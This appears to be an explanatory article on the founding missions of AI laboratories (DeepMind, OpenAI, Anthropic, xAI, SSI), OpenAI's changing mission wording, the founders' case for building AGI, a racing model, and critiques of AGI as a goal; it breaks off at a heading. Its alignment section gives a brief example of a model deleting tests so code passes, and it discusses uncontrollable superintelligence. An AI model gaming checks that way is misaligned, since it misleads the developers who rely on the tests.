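# Founding missions and internal disagreements over AGI and existential risk at AI laboratories

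## What did the AI laboratories say they were founded to do?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other organizations develop the most capable AI models. Several of their founders set out to build AGI while believing that it could end in catastrophe. This has led to more than a decade of argument inside the laboratories about who should control the technology and how fast to build it. "Laboratory" here covers companies, divisions of companies and nonprofits.

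### The basic terms

An AGI could learn bookkeeping or translation and do it about as well as the people in those jobs. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. DQN, an early Google DeepMind system, learned 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, but it was not AGI either because it could learn only games.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go, but it surpassed people only in that game. A superintelligence would have a larger lead over people, and in fields such as chemistry and military strategy as well.

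An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a regime that used AI to hold power forever, even if it killed nobody. A war that killed millions would not count if civilization later recovered.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend or, more ambitiously, what is good. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair software until it passes its tests, and the model deletes the tests. The model has followed the literal request but not done what the programmer intended. Much of the worry about human extinction is that a system too capable for anyone to correct could fail in this way.

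The laboratories do not agree on where AGI begins. In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI set a single threshold, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead, in a paper called *Levels of AGI*. Its levels run from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (at least as good as 50, 90 and 99 percent of skilled adults) to "superhuman". *Levels of AGI* rated narrow and general systems separately, placing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at "superhuman" in its narrow field and the ChatGPT of 2023 at "emerging" in general ability.

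OpenAI's own wording has also changed. Its 2024 web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In October 2026, the description attached to OpenAI's home page was "a system that can solve human-level problems", which is a much lower standard if taken literally. A model that proves hard theorems but needs a person to set up every task would meet it but would not meet the charter's definition. The wording matters because OpenAI has made promises that take effect when somebody comes close to AGI.

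### Six laboratories

Three legal terms recur in the history of these organizations. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend its money on its stated purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A subsidiary is a company that another organization controls, usually by holding most of its voting shares.

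| Laboratory | Founders | Original form | Mission in its own words | Present owner or form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Private British company | Early motto: "solve intelligence" | Google bought it in 2014; now Google DeepMind |
| FAIR (2013) | Facebook, under Mark Zuckerberg, with Yann LeCun as first director | Research division of Facebook | To advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all" | Part of Meta, Facebook's parent company |
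| OpenAI (2015) | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Nonprofit | 2015: digital intelligence "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Public benefit corporation | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation |
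| xAI (2023) | Elon Musk and a team of researchers | Public benefit corporation, a status it dropped in 2024 | To "understand the true nature of the universe" | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Private company | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Private company |

None of these mission statements mentions extinction, and only two contain a word for safety or responsibility. The founders expressed their fears in interviews and letters instead, except at FAIR, whose first director never shared them. The reasons the others gave for building the technology anyway need a separate explanation.

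DeepMind's language has grown more cautious over time. In its motto, DeepMind promised to solve intelligence. Google DeepMind, which absorbed Google's other main AI group, Google Brain, now says on its website that its team is working to build "the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly". It describes AGI as something that may "ultimately" arrive.

### How OpenAI's mission changed

OpenAI has revised its mission more often, or at least more visibly, than its rivals have, and the revisions have become evidence in a public dispute over whether it abandoned its purpose. The earliest versions are in the founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Musk a mission "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", and added that safety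 "should be a first-class requirement".

By December the text no longer mentioned general AI. On December 8 Musk and Altman traded drafts of the opening paragraphs for the public announcement. Both wrote of "digital intelligence", of freedom from any duty to make money, and of spreading AI as widely as possible. Neither draft contained the word "safe". The announcement three days later said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", so someone seems to have added the qualification very late. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted that text for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) copied the same words from OpenAI's website a day after the launch. In a franker passage, quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2015), the announcement said that the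 benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom and that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society".

A Delaware certificate dated December 8, 2015, included in a registration document from OpenAI (2017), created OpenAI, Inc. as a non-stock corporation, which has no shares or shareholders. When it registered in California, OpenAI gave its purpose as research to "advance digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) quoted those words in a letter urging California to consider dissolving OpenAI.

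In April 2018, OpenAI made AGI its official goal in a new charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The charter set OpenAI the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and declared a primary duty to humanity. OpenAI would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this outcome. An unusual promise, the merge-and-assist clause, committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

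From then on OpenAI had two mission statements, because American charities must also describe their mission every year in a tax return, Form 990. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) extracted the wording from each return and compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Return for | What OpenAI changed in the mission line | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: "digital intelligence", plans and capabilities to be shared openly | "safe AI technology" |
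| 2018 | Dropped the promises of a larger community and open sharing | Unchanged |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" | Unchanged |
| 2021 | Wrote "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI would now build the safe technology itself, where before it would help the world do so | Unchanged |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| 2023 | Nothing | Unchanged |
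| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity | None |

The founders had privately given up on permanent openness long before the 2018 deletion. In January 2016 Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to the others that it would make sense "to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI still included the promise of open sharing in its 2016 tax return.

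### Did OpenAI remove safety from its mission?

The last row of the table drew wide attention. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission and connected the change with its turn toward profit. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every previous filing and that the company had removed all safety language from its mission.

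The first of those two claims is wrong, because "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The second is right about the mission line, since every version from 2016 to 2023 contained at least the phrase "safe AI technology" and the 2024 version has nothing similar. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still had both the safety wording and the clause about being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 version also dropped the financial clause, after eight years. This is arguably the greater loss, because that clause was the only part of the statement that ruled something out.

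Still, OpenAI took the new sentence almost word for word from its 2018 charter, where the surrounding paragraphs discuss safety at length. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 also mentions safety on its second page, where it describes AI "that safely benefits humanity" as the reason for setting up a safety committee that May.

Altman signed that return on November 17, 2025, within three weeks of a reorganization. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, which had controlled a for-profit subsidiary since 2019, became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation kept control and held 26 percent of the shares. The timing is consistent with Ebrahim's reading, but OpenAI may simply have wanted one mission sentence for both bodies. In an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General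 (2025), OpenAI accepted that the company and the nonprofit would have an identical mission, as set out in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and that the company would keep publishing the charter. The certificate therefore determines the nonprofit's legal purpose more than the tax form does, although Willison points out that the tax authority can use the form's mission statement to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption.

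The directors of the two bodies can have different duties even though the bodies share a mission. While the terms of the restructuring were still being negotiated, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against it, argued that directors of a public benefit corporation have no default duty to put the charitable mission above all else.

The nonprofit still exists, although some coverage implied otherwise. It has since filed a return for 2025, and a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) put its assets at $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's website carries the short mission sentence, again without "safely".

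OpenAI's recent statements keep the sentence but change the text around it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman's text uses the abbreviation AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. It has no counterpart to the merge-and-assist clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The charter remains public, so the old promise has not been withdrawn, but the newer document does not mention it. Six weeks later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that powerful systems must stay safe, "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". They also set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In 2018 OpenAI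 had written about AGI as an event to prepare for, perhaps one that a single project would bring about, and by 2026 it also described AGI as something to distribute to individuals.

### The evidence and its limits

Companies write mission statements for an audience, and the founders of OpenAI were candid about this with each other. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote of the 2015 announcement. He also wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others did not provide. Such a text is good evidence of what the founders wanted recruits and the public to believe, but weaker evidence of what they would do once the promise became hard to keep.

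Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying, unlike a blog post, but witnesses testify years after the events, often with money at stake. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* recounts that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman acknowledged that he had agreed with the original nonprofit promise and that his stake in the for-profit arm might be worth close to $30 billion. Musk runs a competitor. The judge also stopped Musk from testifying further about human extinction because it lay outside the case, so a historian who had only the transcript could easily underrate how much that fear mattered to the founders.

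Much of what outsiders know about DeepMind's negotiations with Google, or about the days around Altman's dismissal in 2023, comes from journalists who rely on unnamed sources. These journalists can cover events that left no public document, but readers cannot tell whether a source was present or held a grudge, and two newspapers that seem to confirm each other may have spoken to the same person.

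Emails written at the time are the best evidence of what people intended because they are free of hindsight, but some were written to persuade. When Altman first described an AI project to Musk in May 2015, he was courting a possible backer. A larger problem is how the public emails were selected. The *OpenAI Email Archives* combine messages released through Musk's lawsuit with others that OpenAI chose to publish in March and December 2024, while it was defending itself against him. Each side had reason to release what helped its case, and a lawsuit over broken promises tends to bring out messages about promises and money, mostly ones that Musk sent or received. Some passages are blacked out, including the name of a correspondent who warned Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing AI might be "actually very dangerous". OpenAI's early years are much better documented than DeepMind's or Anthropic's,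 mainly because one of its founders sued the others.

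## Why did people who feared AGI decide to build it?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic gave broadly the same answer, although none of them wrote it out as a formal argument. It has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whether or not any particular group takes part.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. Careful builders make a catastrophe less likely.
4. Only people at the frontier can do the necessary safety research or influence the rules.

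If all of this is true, a worried researcher who stays out prevents nothing and gives up a chance to make AGI safer. But the founders disagreed about who could be trusted to build it first, and OpenAI's founders began from a distrust of DeepMind's owner.

### DeepMind and the singleton plan

On October 31, 2009, Shane Legg, then a neuroscience researcher at University College London, gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College. He co-founded DeepMind the following year. Two days after the talk, David Wood wrote up the last of Legg's 43 slides in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009).

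Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms of the kind now called deep learning and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops, where an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent. Meanwhile there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", then the name for a method of keeping an AI safe for humanity however intelligent it became.

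Wood could think of two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which looked very hard because they worked independently all over the world. The other was to find reasons to expect AGI later, which he thought reckless. A reader commented that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which would be "possibly too late".

Legg held a similar view. In a written interview in 2011, he said that an abstract analysis of a human-level AI's safety would be shaky because nobody knew how such an AI would work, which he called "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. He said he did not know how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also feared an arms race if large companies or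 governments began to panic in secret.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, hoped to avoid such a race by concentrating the work in a single project. According to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research center, where they would work only on safe superintelligence. His model was partly the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. Supporters of this idea called it the singleton scenario, in which one careful project builds AGI on behalf of everyone, without rivals.

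The plan addresses the danger on Legg's slide, which came from many groups each having a reason to try its program on a bigger machine before the others did. A single group could stop whenever its results looked alarming. But the plan would require everyone else capable of building AGI to join or hold back, and all of them to trust the person in charge. The evidence that this was the plan is weaker than the evidence of Legg's fears, because it comes from a biographer writing long afterwards and not from a document of the time.

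### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Elon Musk, who later helped set up a rival to DeepMind, feared AI partly because of Hassabis. R&D World's timeline, *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, recounts a visit Hassabis made to SpaceX in 2012 or 2013. Musk described Mars as a refuge in case civilization collapsed, and Hassabis answered that an advanced AI could follow people there. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology. In late 2013 he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, telling Hassabis that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page.

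Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk traced the laboratory's existence to a quarrel with Page. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital minds. Musk wanted the opposite of Google, and concluded that this would be an open-source nonprofit. He also compared advanced AI to a very smart child, whose parents cannot control it once it grows up but can teach it honesty and integrity first (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The comparison implies that the character of the first builder matters a great deal.

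Musk was recalling a private conversation about eleven years later, as a party to a lawsuit. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk dated the conversation to 2015. If that date and the 2013 remark are both right, Musk distrusted Page well before the insult. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk sued out of "sour grapes" over a power struggle he had lost.

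The *OpenAI Email Archives* also shows that Sam Altman, not Musk, first proposed the project. On May 25, 2015, he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He did not argue for either claim. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

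Altman's June 24 proposal called for "individual empowerment" because "the distributed version of the future" seemed the safest to him. Yet he also proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it whenever it was unclear what would be good for the world. The five were Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Musk and Altman. Musk answered "Agree on all". In November, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

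Greg Brockman wrote in March 2016 that spreading AI widely might protect people, because many agents of roughly equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". He was drafting replies to a fact-checker at Wired, and did not claim to have all the answers. A month earlier, Musk had complained that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that its progress was causing him "extreme mental stress".

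DeepMind and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the same fear. Hassabis wanted no rivals because they would rush, whereas Musk and Altman wanted rivals because a lone winner could dominate everyone. Leaving AGI to a single lab fails if its leaders are mistaken or corrupt, and a balance among many fails if attack is much easier than defense. For example, if a thousand people each had an AI that could design a lethal virus and one of them released it, the 999 responsible ones could not recall it.

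### The dispute over openness

OpenAI faced this objection within a week of its launch. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the essay "Should AI Be Open?" on December 17, 2015. On January 2, the unnamed correspondent who warned Musk about open-sourcing sent him a link to it and wrote that openness was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

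Sutskever replied the same morning. He took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody has time to react. He wrote that if this happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Brockman's balance of many agents would not help, because the first system would be too far ahead for the others to catch up.

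Sutskever did not dispute this, so he expected OpenAI to become less open over time. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Brockman took a milder position in March, telling Wired that OpenAI would give away its research for now and might later withhold a dangerous technology, but would always give away the benefits.

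This concession changed the original plan more than its casual tone suggests. If OpenAI publishes its science, outsiders can check the work and build their own systems, which a balance of power requires. If it promises only to share the benefits, they have to trust whoever controls the system. An organization that builds AGI in private and then distributes the gains is fairly close to the singleton that OpenAI's founders set out to prevent. The worry about secrecy has also persisted. kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, wrote of Anthropic that the real risk was a technology kept "behind closed doors" for the rich and powerful.

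### Anthropic and the need for large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the most developed version of the argument. It is a public defense of an existing business, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic justified itself than of what its founders thought when they started the company in 2021.

Anthropic cited scaling laws as its basis for claiming that powerful AI was probably coming. These are regularities that let researchers predict how much a model will improve with more computation and data. The computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which left room for more growth. Anthropic wrote that it would have preferred a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected. It conceded that working on AI might have biased its judgment.

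Anthropic put less weight than OpenAI's founders had on who came first, and much more on the claim that safety research needs the largest models. Anthropic gave four reasons:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them.
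- Researchers have to see how problems and remedies change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence.

Anthropic did not assume that careful work would succeed, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough to make advanced AI safe, and the company's presence matters little. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected to be most useful here. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm". Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might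 be true unless it had enough evidence to the contrary.

Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. The company said it generally did not publish work that only made models more capable. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In a later passage, which kouteiheika quoted, Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier.

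### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to R&D World, he incorporated xAI the same month. The two acts are compatible if he wanted a pause but thought it unlikely, though a pause would also have given a newcomer like xAI time to catch up. In August 2026, he was still explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Frank Landymore (2026) wrote that he could not understand the explanation in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

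Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which still aimed to build the technology. The company planned only one product, so it would not be racing competitors to release a chatbot, but it would still need investors willing to wait.

### How well do the premises hold up?

The claim that somebody will build AGI anyway can mean that humanity will build it eventually, or that it will arrive at about the same time without the new laboratory. Only the second makes joining harmless, because a ten-year delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to work out how to control AGI. Altman thought he could recruit many of the "top ~50" people in the field. If so few people mattered, their decisions could probably have affected when AGI would arrive.

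A good reply is that computers were getting cheaper and groups in many countries were pursuing the same ideas. Even so, Anthropic's own founders helped create the trend that it described as a reason to prepare. By Anthropic's account, members of its founding team developed scaling laws for AI in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. DeepMind underrated scaling at that time and fell behind for a while. Someone else would no doubt have tried very large models, but perhaps not as early as 2020.

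Who builds AGI first matters less if nobody knows how to control it. An uncontrollable superintelligence would be about as dangerous if Hassabis built it as if Page did. Who builds it matters most in Anthropic's intermediate scenario, where the outcome depends on how careful the developer is, and when the system obeys an owner who might abuse it. It also matters more if the leader gains a decisive advantage. If progress is gradual and several laboratories stay close together, being first by a few months may make little difference.

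The founders' own behavior casts doubt on the idea that careful builders lower the danger. DeepMind's founders already feared extinction, but Musk saw their laboratory as the threat because Google owned it and he distrusted its aims. A founder who relies on this premise has to believe that good intentions will survive money and competition in one company after deciding that they would not in another. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's essay, Andy Matuschak called the essay "awfully unpersuasive". He wrote that it did not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it did not address whether other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The criticism is too sweeping, since Anthropic did name competitive races as a danger and said that its concerns shaped its governance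 and hiring, but the company did not explain in any detail why it would resist the pressure itself.

The need for frontier models seems to me-too critics like an excuse, but it is probably the premise with the most technical support.

Researchers can't use small models to study behaviors that appear only in large ones, but they don't need to own the large models. Outsiders could do much of this work if laboratories or governments gave them access, and Musk proposed in 2026 that leading laboratories test each other's models for a week or two before release. Safety research can also improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment work and made chatbots useful enough to sell. Anthropic acknowledged a continuing argument about whether the technique "really" was safety research, and maintained that it was.

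### Does each new laboratory feed the race?

Even if all four premises were true, joining could still be a mistake, because a new competitor changes how the others behave. OpenAI's founders saw this happen on launch day, December 11, 2015. Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that OpenAI had raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. By February Musk was urging "a high sense of urgency" and warning that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

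A more serious example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which, according to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed after a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic was holding Claude back. If Mallaby is right, its restraint did not prevent the acceleration, because OpenAI reacted to what Anthropic might do. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" a few months after the release.

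Musk has since conceded much of the objection. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on AI, and that the effort had ended up speeding up the race. He said Anthropic's split from OpenAI was one of the effects he had not foreseen. Musk has a grievance against OpenAI, but the admission also counts against his own decision to back it. He has stayed in the AI business. In November he mocked Anthropic as a company that could create the superintelligence it fears, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), while Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

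The race might have been fast even without OpenAI, since Google and Facebook were already spending heavily and hiring the same people. The evidence shows that entrants raised the pressure on each other, but not by how much.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the worry mathematically two years before OpenAI was founded. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

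A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

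*s* = μ / (*en*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

The following figures come from putting sample values into the model's formulas. They illustrate how it works and are not forecasts.

| What teams know | Enmity | μ | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
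| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. The last row is an exception, where adding teams does not increase the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If skill matters a lot, a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so it has less reason to take risks.

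Knowing teams' capabilities can also increase the risk. In the model, with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This result concerns information about who is ahead, not the publication of scientific methods, so it does not settle the dispute between Sutskever and OpenAI's critics.

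Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Hassabis's singleton would have gone furthest, with a single project, and OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause promised something similar for the last stage of the race. The model gives a reason to fear extra competitors, but it doesn't test the founders' main claim, that an unusually careful one could make up for the harm. Every team in the model follows the same rule, so none is more careful by conviction, and none can reduce the danger by sharing safety research or supporting regulation.

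### When would joining be worth it?

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful group does not try to build AGI. If the group tries, it has a 30 percent chance of building AGI first, in which case its care halves the risk. But its entry also makes everyone hurry.

Suppose the extra hurry raises everyone's risk to 12 percent. The risk is then 12 percent in the 70 percent of cases where somebody else wins, and 6 percent in the 30 percent where the group wins. The total is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2 percent, so the group has made the world slightly more dangerous. If its arrival raises the risk only to 11 percent, the total is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 9.35 percent, and joining was the better choice.

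The break-even point is about 11.8 percent, so a group with these advantages can raise everyone's risk by about 1.8 percentage points, a little under 18 percent of its original level, before joining does more harm than good. With only a 10 percent chance of winning, the limit would be about 5 percent of the original level. These proportions don't depend on the starting risk, so two people who put the danger at 5 and 50 percent could agree about whether to join, provided they agreed about the other quantities.

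Nobody knows any of these numbers. Even Legg, a specialist, put the danger at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%." A laboratory can estimate its chance of winning from its staff, money and computing power. It is harder to estimate how much its care would reduce the risk, because no one has yet had to control a superintelligence. Its effect on rivals is harder still to estimate, because that depends on what they would have done otherwise.

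The calculation also leaves out benefits and harms that do not depend on winning. Safety research that rivals adopted would lower the risk even if one of them won. But a new laboratory may also inspire others. If the group in the example raised the risk to 11 percent, but its success drew in two more companies that pushed it to 13 percent, the total would be 11.05 percent even if the group's own chance of winning stayed the same. When Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015, he considered what would happen if Google came first, but not who might later leave OpenAI to compete with it.

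## Which researchers rejected the AGI goal or the extinction warning?

The founders reasoned that somebody would build AGI, so careful people should build it first. Many of their colleagues rejected a premise of this argument. Some thought AGI was too vague to be a goal. Others found extinction far-fetched, or thought that talk of it distracted from the harm AI was already doing. A more recent group expects powerful AI but doubts that it can change society quickly. A researcher can hold one of these views without the others. Yann LeCun, for example, does not fear machines as capable as people and has spent years trying to build them.

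### Is AGI too vague to guide research?

Sixteen researchers, two of them at Google, made the most thorough case against AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, did not argue that AGI is impossible. They argued that the idea aggravates six problems that AI research already had:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use one word for different goals and so never discuss which goal they want.
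- **Bad science.** If nobody has specified what "understanding" means, no experiment can refute the claim that a model has it.
- **Presumed neutrality.** Any definition of intelligence ranks some abilities above others. That is a judgment of value, but researchers often present it as a technical choice.
- **Goal lottery.** Luck and money select the goal. Researchers chase top scores on standard tests because high scores bring funding and reputation, even when the tests predict little about real use.
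- **Generality debt.** Developers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion.** People from other disciplines, or without huge computing budgets, have little say over a technology that is supposed to affect everyone.

OpenAI is a good example of the first problem. Its charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed an agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very good advertising system might meet that profit threshold without meeting the charter's definition.

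Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They admitted that they could not rule out the alternative of defining AGI better, as Morris, Legg and their co-authors tried to do in *Levels of AGI*. But they thought people like AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which is hard to combine with many specific goals. They also thought the words "general" and "intelligence" would always invite people to imagine a utopia or a catastrophe and then ask for more money and power.

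The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that even the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. That may be true, but "medicine" also covers a mix of things, and people still regulate it.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a good reason to distrust a laboratory's announcement that it has reached AGI. It is not much of a reason to dismiss the danger, because a program that can shut down hospitals is dangerous whatever it is called. The progress of 2026 has not weakened the objection that the term is vague, and may have strengthened it, because a single threshold is harder to apply to models that are excellent at some intellectual work and poor at other work.

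### Is extinction far-fetched?

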